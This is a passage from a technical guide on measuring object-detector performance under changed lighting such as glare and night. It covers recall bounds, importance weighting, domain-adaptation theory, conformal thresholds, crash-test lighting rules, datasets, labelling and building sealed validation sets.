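The labels can also become less complete as the light gets worse, because annotators draw boxes only around what they can see. Suppose glare affects 100 cars and hides 40 of them from the annotators. If the detector finds 30 of the 60 labeled cars and none of the hidden ones, measured recall is 0.50, but the detector found only 30% of all the cars. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error of the measured recall but does not correct for the 40 unlabeled cars.

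### A mixture of ordinary light and glare

How much does the average hide? Take a detector with a recall of 0.92 in ordinary light and 0.30 in glare, and let *w* be the share of objects that appear in glare. Total recall is

(1 − *w*) · 0.92 + *w* · 0.30

If 1% of objects in the held-out images are in glare, overall recall is 0.914. If the same detector is then used on a west-facing road where 30% of objects are in glare, overall recall falls to 0.734, even though its recall in each kind of light is unchanged.

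If the held-out set contained no glare, its recall of 0.92 does not limit the recall in glare, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With 30% of objects in glare, overall recall could then be anywhere from 0.7 · 0.92 = 0.644 to 0.644 + 0.3 = 0.944. The last column of the table gives this range for other shares of objects in glare.

| Share of objects in glare | Total recall if recall in glare is 0.30 | Possible total if recall in glare is unknown |
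|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 1% | 0.914 | 0.911 to 0.921 |
| 10% | 0.858 | 0.828 to 0.928 |
| 30% | 0.734 | 0.644 to 0.944 |

The width of the range equals the share of objects in glare and does not depend on the number of test images. The table treats the 0.92 as exact, but if it comes from 10,000 objects, its margin of 0.014 widens the bottom range slightly, to between 0.634 and 0.954. A million objects in ordinary light would shrink that margin to 0.0014 and bring the range back to almost exactly 0.644 to 0.944. Collecting more would leave it there, because objects in ordinary light provide no information about the missing number for glare.

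Labeling a few images with glare narrows the range much more. If a team labels 100 independent objects in glare and the detector finds 30, recall in glare lies between 0.164 and 0.436 with 95% confidence. Overall recall then lies between 0.693 and 0.775, a range about a quarter as wide as before.

A held-out set with a little glare in it helps measure performance in glare only if those results are examined separately. Two detectors might both have a recall of 0.92 in ordinary light, while one finds 30% of objects in glare and the other finds 90%. If 1% of the objects in the set are in glare, the detectors' overall recalls are 0.914 and 0.920. The difference of 0.006 is smaller than the margin of error of 0.014 for 10,000 objects, so overall recall can't reliably show which detector misses most objects in glare.

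Precision is harder to bound than recall because it averages over boxes instead of objects, and the number of boxes a detector draws can change with the light. Suppose a detector draws 644 correct boxes and 56 false ones for 700 objects in ordinary light, and 90 correct boxes and 10 false ones for 300 objects in glare. Its total precision is 734/800, or 0.918, almost the same as the 0.92 in ordinary light, because it drew few false boxes in glare, even though it missed 210 of the 300 objects there. If it had drawn thousands of boxes around reflections, precision would have fallen toward zero. Precision measured without glare therefore sets no useful lower bound on precision with glare.

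Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, give a real example of a test set whose mix of day and night images leads to the wrong choice of detector. They trained one detector on daytime images from BDD100K and another on day and night images, then tested both on 1,000 day images and 100 night images. The day-only detector scored slightly higher, with an mAP@0.5 of 0.467 against 0.462. When they added more real night images to the test, the day-only detector scored lower, at 0.427 against 0.443. The gap was much larger on night images alone, at 0.354 against 0.411. The lead of 0.005 in the original test could well be chance, since the paper reports no uncertainty for it, but a buyer who relied on the overall score would still have picked the detector that is clearly worse at night.

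The other experiment, with wildlife cameras, is more extreme. The task was only to decide whether a picture contained an animal, and most of the night pictures were greyscale infrared images. A model trained on day pictures had an F1 of 0.711 on day pictures and 0.073 on night pictures. On a test set of 864 day pictures and 100 night pictures, its F1 was 0.705, only 0.006 below its daytime score, even though it failed almost completely at night.

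### Importance weighting

If the problem is a wrong mix of images, one can try to correct the mix by calculation. Importance weighting gives each labelled example a weight

weight(*x*) = *p*(*x* in use) / *p*(*x* in development)

and takes a weighted average of the results. Examples that are twice as common in use count double, and examples that are rarer in use count for less. Under covariate shift, where the correct labels for a given image stay the same, the weighted average on development data has the same expected value as the plain average in use.

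In the glare example, the development set has 1% of its objects in glare and the road has 30%. An object in glare gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and any other object gets 0.70/0.99 = 0.71. The weighted recall is

0.99 · 0.71 · 0.92 + 0.01 · 30 · 0.30 = 0.73

which is the right answer for the road. Here, where the lighting groups are known, the calculation amounts to averaging the recall of each group with the new shares. Importance weighting is more general because the weights can vary from image to image. A common way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish development images from images recorded in use, which need no boxes for this purpose.

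The method fails when a condition is absent from the development images. If none of them had glare, the weight for glare would be 0.30/0, which is undefined, and there would be no glare results to weight. The same problem arises when the images cover only part of a condition. If all the glare images show a veil over the picture and none shows a saturated patch, a weight of 30 makes the veiled images stand in for saturated ones, and the corrected recall is probably too high.

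Large weights are also expensive. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 100 objects in glare each have a weight of 30 and the other 9,900 each have a weight of 0.71, the effective sample size is about 1,050. The corrected recall depends so heavily on the 100 objects in glare that it is about as uncertain as recall from an unweighted sample a tenth the size of the full 10,000 labelled objects. Weights also cannot correct concept shift, such as when glare turns the image of a car into a blank white patch.

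### What theory can say about a new domain

Some results limit the change in performance without assuming that the development set contains every condition. The simplest, which Miller and colleagues use to summarise the classical theory, is

|accuracy in development − accuracy in use| ≤ distance between the two distributions

One suitable distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If objects in glare make up 30% of objects in use and none in development, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.30. The bound then puts overall recall between 0.62 and 1. This range is correct but wider than the 0.644 to 0.944 in the table, because the bound doesn't use the fact that the other 70% of objects are unchanged.

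Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived a better-known bound in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that assign one of two labels to each input. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

error in use ≤ error in development + ½*D* + *λ*

**The error in development** is the share of wrong answers on the old distribution, which a held-out set estimates well.

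***D***, which the paper calls the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ with respect to the family of classifiers H. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate in development and at some rate in use, and ½*D* is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Measuring disagreement requires no correct labels, so unlabelled images from the new setting are enough to estimate *D*, at least in principle.

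***λ*** is the joint error, the smallest sum of error in development and error in use that any single classifier in the family achieves. It is small if one classifier can do well in both settings, and large if the correct answers in the two settings contradict each other.

Suppose the error in development is 0.08, the most extreme pair of classifiers disagrees on 2% of the old images and 20% of the new ones, and *λ* is 0.05. The bound is then 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.31, but the actual error could be 0.09 or 0.30. For large neural networks, ½*D* can easily be close to 1, because a flexible family may well contain two networks that agree on every ordinary image and disagree on every image with glare. The bound for such a family is above 100%.

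A more basic problem is that *λ* can't be calculated without labels from the place where the detector is used. Two towns could have cameras that record exactly the same images, including white patches at the end of the road. The patches might nearly always be empty sky in one town but usually hide an oncoming car in the other. The error in development and *D* would be the same for both towns, since neither depends on the towns' labels. But a classifier that answers "no car" for every white patch would nearly always be right in the first town and usually be wrong in the second. Only *λ* can account for this difference. A team that has a sample of the labels needed to calculate *λ* can measure its detector's error directly and doesn't need the bound.

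The theorem's proof does not cover object detection. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, and two classifiers either agree or disagree. Two detectors may agree that there is a car but place the box differently, or find the same cars but disagree about a reflection. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on the IoU limit and the threshold. Average precision also isn't an average of errors over images. One could apply the theorem to a simpler question, such as whether a fixed patch of the image contains a pedestrian, but the result would not apply to the detector's recall or mAP. For detectors, the bound is useful only as an analogy, mainly because it separates a visible change in the images from a possible change in the labels.

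### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to adjust a detector's output so that errors stay below a chosen rate, rather than measuring how often a fixed detector errs. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* uses a method of this kind.

For example, an operating threshold can be set using 99 labelled pedestrians that played no part in training. Each pedestrian's score is the confidence of the best matching box, or zero if no box matches. The threshold is the tenth lowest score. If a new pedestrian comes from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 100. The detector therefore finds at least 90% of new pedestrians from that source on average. If ten or more of the 99 have no matching box, the threshold drops to zero, and even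 keeping every box may not achieve 90%.

The method requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution, but the new example must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Its guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 1% of pedestrians are in glare, the detector can miss every one of them and still keep its overall miss rate at 10%.

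When the light changes, the held-out images and the new images are no longer exchangeable. Suppose that at the chosen threshold the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 70% in glare. If 30% of pedestrians are in glare, it misses 0.7 · 10% + 0.3 · 70% = 28% overall. The total variation distance again bounds the increase. If the guaranteed miss rate is at most 10% and the distance is 0.30, the miss rate in the new light is at most 40%. The same effect occurred in practice when Taylor and colleagues' clear-day threshold exceeded its miss limit at night.

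Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of light. Nine pedestrians in glare are formally enough for a 90% guarantee if the threshold is set at the lowest of their nine scores. But this requires labelled examples in glare and a way to recognise glare while the detector is running, and the lower threshold may again cause too many false alarms. A weighted version of conformal prediction weights the calibration scores by the same ratio used in importance weighting, so it also needs examples of every condition.

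### When old and new scores rise together

These results describe what could happen, and the worst case may be rare. One defense of held-out testing is that no adversary chooses the detectors. If detectors that do better on ordinary images have nearly always done better on unusual ones too, the held-out score gives information about performance in lighting that the held-out images don't include.

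There is good evidence in image classification that models with higher accuracy on held-out images are often more accurate on images from other distributions too. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on both kinds of images. They plotted one accuracy against the other, with both scales stretched near 0% and 100%, and for many shifts the points lay almost on a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation between models in accuracy on the new images that the line accounts for.

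| Change between the two test sets | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again by a similar procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects with different lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Small photographs with changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
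| The same cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Training longer, adding images from the same source and changing the network size moved a model along the line but not off it. The two rows that involve light both show a strong correlation, but neither involves object detection. The rendered objects come from a task of estimating an object's position and orientation.

The same paper offers a reason based on a simple model, in which each image consists of a signal that identifies its class plus random noise. If the shift weakens the signal and strengthens the noise in all directions alike, every linear classifier loses accuracy according to nearly the same rule. For example, if the ratio of signal to noise falls to 70% of its old value, classifiers with 99%, 95% and 90% accuracy drop to about 95%, 87% and 82% respectively, so their order stays the same.

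The rule fails when the added noise is independent in every pixel, with an R² of only 0.44. R² was 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together. Photon noise is also independent from pixel to pixel before the camera processes the image, so real darkness may be closer to the case with an R² of 0.44 than the brightness row in the table suggests. The researchers didn't test this.

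For detectors, the nearest equivalent is *COCO-O* by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), a test set of 6,782 images with the same 80 classes as COCO. Its images show objects in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade models. The team fitted a line to the scores of 11 older detectors and found that each extra point of mAP on COCO went with 0.45 extra points on COCO-O. A common version of Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, close to the 16.8 the line predicts. The team also ranked 53 stronger detectors on both sets, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order.

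This supports the defence, but the same data contain large exceptions. UniverseNet and GLIP-L both have a COCO mAP near 51, but UniverseNet scored 24.8 on the new images and GLIP-L scored 48.0. GLIP-L was trained on a huge collection of images with text, and Mao and colleagues caution that such detectors may have seen similar pictures in training. Smaller exceptions occur without extra data. DETR outscores a Faster R-CNN with a larger network on COCO (42.0 to 39.4) but scores lower on the new images (17.1 to 19.1). COCO-O also doesn't test light separately. Some of its weather images are dark, but others show things like a tattoo of a dog, which is a very different challenge from a dog in front of headlights. The slope of 0.45 therefore can't be used to predict a loss at night.

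Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, tested three detectors that search for objects named in a text prompt. OWL-ViT and YOLO-World each lost about 40% of their mAP from COCO to COCO-O, while Grounding DINO lost only 14%, from 48.4 to 41.5. The 14% figure is doubtful because the 48.4 comes from Grounding DINO's original paper, and the new tests named only the classes present in each image, which makes false alarms less likely. In the same study, Grounding DINO scored 26.1 on COCO images with the mildest change of brightness and 24.9 with the most severe. Its score fell 22 points from the baseline at the mildest change but only 1.2 more at the most severe, which suggests that the baseline and the tests were not comparable.

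### Why a correlation cannot certify a detector

There are known exceptions beyond detectors with unusual training data. Miller and colleagues also trained models to recognise tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the held-out samples scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on samples from the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Like a change in lighting, a change in stain alters colour and contrast without changing the correct label.

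Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can cause models with higher held-out accuracy to do worse on shifted data. A model can fit a wrong label by using some accidental detail of the image. This may do little harm on images like those in the training set, but after a shift the accidental details change and the errors add up. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers, not for detectors, but driving datasets also contain wrong labels, such as missing and misplaced boxes, and a lot of irrelevant background.

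Even a perfect correlation between held-out scores and night scores would not show how well any one detector works at night, because correlation only reflects how the detectors compare with each other. Suppose three detectors score 40, 45 and 50 mAP on held-out images. The correlation is 1 if they score 36, 40.5 and 45 at night, but it is also 1 if they score 8, 9 and 10. The held-out scores identify the best detector in both cases, but in the second case none of the three is fit for use in a car at night. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared clear weather, fog, rain and night driving and found detections least stable at night, so a steep loss is a practical possibility.

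Predicting a detector's performance in changed light from its held-out score requires the slope and height of the line relating the two for that particular change. Finding them normally takes labelled images in that light and a set of other detectors to test on them. The prediction also assumes that the new detector belongs to the same family as the ones tested. Hashemi and colleagues' two detectors did not share a line. The one trained on day images was slightly better by day (0.526 against 0.517) but clearly worse at night, because the other's training had included night images. Choosing the detector with the best held-out score is reasonable when the candidates share the same training images and differ only in size or training time. There is much less reason to expect the ranking to hold at night when the products come from two suppliers and their training data is unknown.

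*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a possible way to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. Where accuracy on old and new data follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree tends to follow a similar one. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a team could run several networks on unlabelled night images, use their agreement to find the line, and estimate accuracy from it. For a classifier this estimate may be good, and it costs much less than annotation. But the networks can agree on a wrong answer, as they probably would if they all mistook a saturated white patch for sky. Checking for this requires at least some correctly labelled night images.

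## Choosing lighting conditions and building reserved validation sets

Building a reserved validation set starts with a list of variables that anyone can measure or calculate. Words such as "night" and "glare" are too vague, because two teams could follow the same instruction and collect very different images.

### Describing the light in numbers

Testers miss fewer risks when they work from a list ordered by observing system, environment and target, as in Williams's framework, than when they test ad hoc. For a camera in a car, the system includes the exposure settings, windscreen and the car's own headlights. The environment includes the sun, street lamps and road surface. The table covers the most important lighting variables.

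| Variable | Where the value comes from | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | Time and position | Ignores clouds and buildings |
| Angle between sun and camera axis | Time, position and heading | Ignores clouds and buildings |
| Illuminance in lux | Light meter | Depends on where the meter is and which way it faces |
| Share of saturated pixels | The image | Depends on the camera's exposure control |
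| Light source in or out of frame | Calculation for the sun, an annotator for lamps | A source just outside the frame can still cause glare |
| Street lighting | Map of lamps or an annotator | Uneven between lamps |
| Wet road | An annotator | Wipers and rain sensors miss roads that stay wet after rain |

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface. It is about 100,000 lux in direct summer sun, 10 on a lit street and 0.2 under a full moon. When the sun is 9° above the horizon, a meter lying flat on the road receives only 16% (sin 9°) of the direct sunlight that a meter facing the sun would. A forward-facing camera on a car driving toward the sun also faces the sun, so glare can be severe even when the reading on the road is modest.

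At night, the light level on the road changes every few metres. If lamps 8 metres high stand 30 metres apart and shine equally in all directions, the road midway between two of them gets about a fifth of the light directly under one. Real street lamps send more light sideways to reduce this difference. A car headlamp that directs 10,000 candela at a pedestrian 50 metres away adds 10,000/50², or 4 lux, which is twenty times the light of a full moon. A useful record therefore includes whether the high beams were on.

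Lux also weights colours by the sensitivity of the human eye, which differs from a camera's. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a robot arm inside a closed box with eight adjustable lamps. Their meter read 335 lux when the lamps were pure green and 72 when they were pure blue. Much of this difference probably reflects the eye's low sensitivity to blue. Two streets with equal lux readings, one under orange sodium lamps and one under white LEDs, may therefore produce quite different camera images.

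The share of saturated pixels describes what the camera recorded. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60°, the sun's disc is only about 15 pixels across, less than 0.01% of the picture. If 3% of the pixels are saturated, nearly all of them must come from the sky, flare and reflections. But this share is a poor basis for choosing images to compare two cameras. The camera that performs better in direct sun saturates fewer pixels, so its hardest scenes would drop out of the glare group.

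### Calculating where the sun is

The sun's position follows from the date, the time and the place. The calculation needs the latitude *L*, the sun's declination *δ* (its angle north or south of the equator, which changes with the date) and the hour angle *t*, which is 15° for every hour since solar noon. The elevation *e* above the horizon is then

sin *e* = sin *L* · sin *δ* + cos *L* · cos *δ* · cos *t*

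and the compass direction *z* of the sun, counted clockwise from north, follows from

cos *z* = (sin *δ* − sin *e* · sin *L*) / (cos *e* · cos *L*)

This second formula gives the morning direction. In the afternoon, one subtracts the result from 360°. For a level camera, the angle between its axis and the sun is

cos(angle) = cos *e* · cos(*z* − heading)

Suppose a car is in Frankfurt (50.1° north, 8.7° east) at 17:30 summer time (15:30 UTC) on 15 October. The longitude adds 35 minutes to UTC and the equation of time, a seasonal correction, adds 14, so solar time is 16:19 and the hour angle is 64.8°. The sun's declination is −8.7°. The formula gives sin *e* = −0.116 + 0.270 = 0.154, an elevation of 8.9°. The sun's direction is 245°, slightly south of west-southwest.

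If the car is driving on a heading of 250°, the sun is 10° from the camera axis, well inside the camera's 60° by 36° field of view, and every object ahead is backlit. For a second car driving the opposite way on the same street at the same moment, the sun is 170° from the camera axis, and the objects ahead are fully lit from the front. Sunset is about an hour away, so an annotator would probably label both images "daytime".

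Finer time-of-day labels don't necessarily isolate the effect of glare. BDD100K labels each image as daytime, night, dawn/dusk or undefined, and Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) scored detectors on each group in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*. A YOLOv7 detector fine-tuned only on daytime images had an mAP@0.5 of 60.1 by day, 58.0 at dawn and dusk and 49.5 at night. The small drop at dawn and dusk could mean that twilight is harmless, or it could be an average over many easy images and a few with the sun ahead. The dawn/dusk label doesn't separate these two kinds of image.

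The calculation works only if the time stamps are correct. Mistaking summer time for standard time in the example would put the sun on the horizon, almost 9° too low. Satellite positioning can provide the heading while the car is moving, but this heading becomes unreliable when the car stops. The calculation also can't show whether a cloud or a building blocked the sun, so someone must check the selected images or combine the angle with the share of saturated pixels.

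### What official tests specify

Crash-avoidance tests already set limits for some of these variables, and their lighting rules show which conditions regulators consider testable. However, these tests evaluate a whole car, which may have radar as well as a camera, so a pass doesn't measure the detector's recall.

The strictest example is the US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127. The August 2026 eCFR version of *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux on the test surface and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, excluding the tested car's own lights. Testers run the dark tests separately with low beams and high beams. The table gives the highest speed at which the car must avoid a collision or, in the last row, unnecessary braking.

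| Test | Daylight | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, stopped or moving | 100 km/h | no test |
| Adult crossing from the right | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Adult crossing from the left | 60 km/h | no test |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 50 km/h | no test |
| Adult standing in the lane | 55 km/h | 55 km/h |
| Adult walking along the lane | 65 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Steel plate or gap between two parked cars (must not brake) | 80 km/h | no test |

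The gap between the two lighting levels, from 0.2 to 2,000 lux, spans a factor of 10,000 and includes almost all lit streets and most of twilight. The rule also excludes runs toward or away from the sun when it is less than 15° high and within 25° horizontally of the car's line of travel. Both cars in the Frankfurt example would be excluded. The road must be dry and the windscreen clean, so the tests avoid wet reflections and most of the glare that dirt causes. They also do not check for false braking at night, when a detector could mistake a reflection for an object.

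These exclusions make the tests repeatable, but they also leave out a lot of driving. On 15 October in Frankfurt, the sun spends about 3 hours and 25 minutes between the horizon and 15°, almost a third of the time it is up. If cars drove equally often in all directions and at all hours of daylight, they would spend 4% to 5% of their driving time that day heading within 25° of a low sun, ignoring clouds. The share would be much higher for cars driving west in the evening.

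The rule's timetable is uncertain. The August text sets the deadline for most manufacturers at 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the US road-safety agency (NHTSA) proposed moving it to September 2031, as announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal open to public comment. The agency's reasons include preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Carmakers have also challenged the rule in court. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, that case had been on hold since February 2025 and remained so in spring 2026.

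Euro NCAP rates car safety for buyers in Europe. Version 1.2 of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) dates from July 2026 and belongs to the rating scheme introduced that January. The scheme's bulletin on dim light, *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025), refers to EN 13201, the European standard for road lighting. Another Euro NCAP bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), covers variations on the standard tests, including different speeds and starting positions.

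The trade publication Driving Vision News describes an earlier programme, apparently Euro NCAP's, in which two thirds of the points came from daytime tests. All but one of its night tests used street lighting and low beams, and the other used high beams on an unlit road. The US rule tests in near-total darkness, so a good result under one is weak evidence of a good result under the other.

ISO 21448, the international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot cope with the light. Under the standard, developers identify *triggering conditions*, the specific circumstances in a scene that set off hazardous behaviour because of a limitation in the system. For example, low sun ahead, a pedestrian in a light coat and a camera with a narrow dynamic range could together cause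 the system to miss the pedestrian, though low sun alone may do no harm. The standard requires developers to test known triggering conditions and search for unknown ones, but lets them choose the lighting levels.

### Choosing the groups

Seven variables with three levels each give 2,187 combinations, and 200 images for each would come to more than 437,000 images. A team can't cover them all, so it has to choose a few groups. Good choices are conditions that are common where the system will work, that damage the image in different ways, or that could lead to serious accidents. One possible selection for a road camera uses limits from the US rule.

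| Group | Limits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | At least 2,000 lux, no low sun ahead or behind | None (the baseline) |
| Low sun ahead | Unobstructed sun, 0–15° high, within 25° of the heading | Glare and backlight |
| Low sun behind | The same elevation, within 25° of the opposite direction | Long shadows, bright reflections |
| Twilight | Sun 0–6° below the horizon | Fading light, few similar training images |
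| Lit street at night | Street lamps on, no oncoming headlights | Uneven light, noise |
| Unlit road at night | At most 0.2 lux without the car's own lights | Noise, objects outside the headlight beam |
| Oncoming headlights | Night, at least one headlight in frame | Flare and saturation |

The groups don't overlap, so their recalls can later be combined into an average for a particular road. They also leave gaps, such as heavily overcast afternoons below 2,000 lux, which a report should list as untested. Wet roads could be a separate label on each image, since a road can be wet in any group. Storing the measured values with the group name lets someone change a group's limits later without relabelling anything.

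The team must choose the images without looking at the detector's output. If the team searches its recordings for failures and labels the ones with bright skies "glare", recall in that group will be low for any detector. Removing images that look unusable makes the measured recall too high, because the camera will also produce such images on the road.

### What public collections cover

It is worth checking which groups existing collections can fill before recording anything. The table compares eight collections. Most contain driving or street scenes with boxes, but ACDC has pixel outlines from which users can derive boxes. The table also lists *RoboLight*, a collection of robot recordings, because it includes measurements of the light itself.

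| Collection | Size | Light covered | Condition label | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (2018) | About 35,000 day and 27,000 night training images | Day, dawn/dusk, night | One time-of-day label per image | No sun angle or illuminance |
| NightOwls (2018) | 279,000 video frames from 40 recordings | Night roads in three countries | The whole set is night | Pedestrians and riders only, few separate recordings |
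| ExDark (2019) | 7,363 photographs | Ten kinds of low light, from weak lamps to twilight | Lighting type per image | Mixed photographs, few of them from a car |
| ACDC (2021) | 4,006 images, about 1,000 at night | Night, fog, rain, snow | Condition per image | Few night images, no low-sun group |
| NOD (2021) | About 7,000 photographs | Streets at night | The whole set is low light | Only people, bicycles and cars |
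| LLVIP (2021) | 15,488 pairs of visible and infrared images | Mostly very dark streets | Infrared partner for each image | Pedestrians only, fixed viewpoints |
| Zenseact Open Dataset (2023) | About 100,000 driving images | Day and night in 14 European countries | Time of day and sun elevation | No ready-made group for sun ahead |
| *RoboLight* (2026) | 2,800 recordings of a robot arm | Light of known colour, direction and strength | Measured lux and lamp positions | Indoors, not made for detector tests |

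Existing datasets cover darkness well but hardly cover low sun. GLARE, a dataset of traffic signs in sun glare, is a rare exception. If a dataset records time, position and heading, the formulas above can be used to find images with the sun ahead, even if nobody labelled them as such.

Suppliers may also have trained their detectors on public images, and a buyer usually can't find out. Images that the buyer recorded and never published are much safer for testing a purchased product.

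### Recording the missing conditions

A team can also use the sun formulas to calculate the dates and times when the sun will be low and straight ahead on any given street, then drive the street in both directions. Repeating the drive at noon and at night adds groups of images with the same buildings and trees, so that differences in scenery aren't mistaken for effects of the light.

Differences in image content can affect a detector's score more than differences in light. Pavlitska and colleagues trained a YOLOv7 detector on day and night images together, and it had an mAP@0.5 of 59.7 by day, 56.5 at night and 78.7 on images whose time of day was "undefined". Better light alone can't explain the 19-point lead over the day images. The undefined images probably contain easier objects or fewer classes, and a night set that isn't matched to the day set for content could differ from it in the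 same way.

*RoboLight* matched its recordings closely by changing only the light. A person guided a robot arm through a task once, and the robot then repeated the movement under every light setting. The team calibrated the lamps before each session and took every illuminance reading three times. The left lamp alone gave 73 lux, the right lamp alone 76, and both together 144, within 4% of the 149 expected from adding them. Nobody can control a street this tightly, but a test track with a dummy pedestrian comes close.

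Each recording should include UTC time, position, heading, exposure time, gain, headlight setting and the state of the windscreen. Recording on many days matters more than recording for a long time on each one.

### Labelling objects that annotators can hardly see

Objects that annotators can't see drop out of the measured recall, and they can also make the better of two detectors look worse.

Suppose a set of night images contains 100 pedestrians and the annotators label 60 of them. Detector A finds 45 of the labelled pedestrians and none of the others, and it draws 5 boxes where nobody is standing. Detector B finds the same 45 and draws 5 false boxes too, but it also finds 20 unlabelled pedestrians. The evaluation code counts those 20 correct boxes as false alarms.

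| | Measured recall | Measured precision | True recall | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Detector B | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

A looks clearly better when the labels are incomplete, but B is better on both measures once they are complete. Annotators therefore need information that the detector does not get, and there are several ways to provide it.

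A second camera beside the first can take a paired exposure, longer for dark areas or shorter for areas near a bright light. The annotator draws the box in the clearer picture and transfers it to the test image. The cameras must fire at the same moment, and the transfer must correct for the distance between them, a correction that matters most for nearby objects. If a single camera takes the two exposures in turn, moving objects shift between them.

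LLVIP's annotators drew their boxes on the infrared images, where people stand out from the cooler background, and copied them to the aligned visible images. ACDC's annotators could consult a picture of the same place in clear conditions. That picture helps with labeling buildings and road edges but not pedestrians, who are no longer in the same positions.

When glare hides a pedestrian, annotators can estimate her position from neighbouring frames, since she may be visible half a second earlier and later. If the left edge of her box is at pixel 400 in frame 0 and at pixel 460 in frame 20, straight-line interpolation puts it at 424 in frame 8. This assumes the car and the pedestrian both move steadily, so annotators should check the result wherever the car was turning or braking.

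Lidar measures distances with its own laser pulses, so it works in complete darkness, but its measurements become sparse at long range. With beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, a pedestrian 80 metres away reflects only about six points, too few to distinguish the pedestrian from a post. The time between the laser pulse and the camera image also matters, because an object approaching at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds.

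Staged scenes avoid the problem because the team knows where it placed each person or dummy. They are less varied than real streets, so they are better for checking the other labels than for replacing them.

Because some objects will remain doubtful, it helps to mark each box as visible in the test image, known only from other evidence, or uncertain. A team can then report recall for the visible objects and for all known objects. If recall is high for visible objects but low for all known objects, the camera has lost the information, and training on more images will probably not help much. Evaluation code can ignore uncertain areas, so that a predicted box there counts neither for nor against the detector. But annotators who mark every patch of glare as uncertain remove the hardest part of the test, so the number of ignored areas should be reported with the score.

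### Splitting by drive and place

A reserved validation set must not contain near-copies of training images. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car moves less than half a metre between frames, so neighbouring images are nearly identical. If 10% of a video's frames are randomly assigned to the validation set, 99% of those frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.1²). The detector can then score well by memorizing a particular parked car under a particular lamp.

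Splitting by drive prevents overlap between the training and validation sets by keeping all the frames from one trip in the same set. BDD100K carries less risk of overlap than raw video because its labelled images come from different clips, but the 100,000 clips come from roughly 50,000 trips, so two clips may show the same trip. Pavlitska and colleagues randomly split the official training images into 90% for training and 10% for validation, and used the official validation images for the final test because the official test labels are not public. Their random split may have put images from the same trip in both sets, which could make the validation scores somewhat too high.

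Drives on different days can cover the same street, so splitting images by day can put the same buildings, lamps and often the same parked cars in both the training and validation sets. Splitting by place means assigning whole neighbourhoods or routes to one set and discarding images near the boundary. This is difficult because a single trip may cross several neighbourhoods. The team can cut such trips at the boundary or, better, plan the reserved routes in another town from the start. Each lighting group should include several places so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual road.

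After splitting, a search for near-duplicates can catch mistakes. One common method reduces each image to a short code based on its coarse pattern of light and dark, then looks for similar codes. Many unrelated night images show a bright patch of road in the middle of a black frame, so this method may produce many false matches. Comparing positions and times is more reliable where the recordings include them.

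### Keeping the set sealed

Even a perfectly separated validation set loses its value if developers keep using it to make decisions. Suppose a team has 400 labelled objects in glare and tries 50 versions of a detector, all with a true recall of 0.50. Chance alone gives each measured recall a standard deviation of 0.025. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 0.56 on average. The team would report an improvement of about six points that would not appear on new images. Versions of one detector usually make similar errors, so the real effect tends to be smaller, but choosing the best score always biases the result upward.

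Developers also learn from a validation set without training the detector on it. If they see that the detector misses cyclists in front of wet tunnel exits, they may add training images of that scene. The detector improves there, while similar failures elsewhere go unnoticed.

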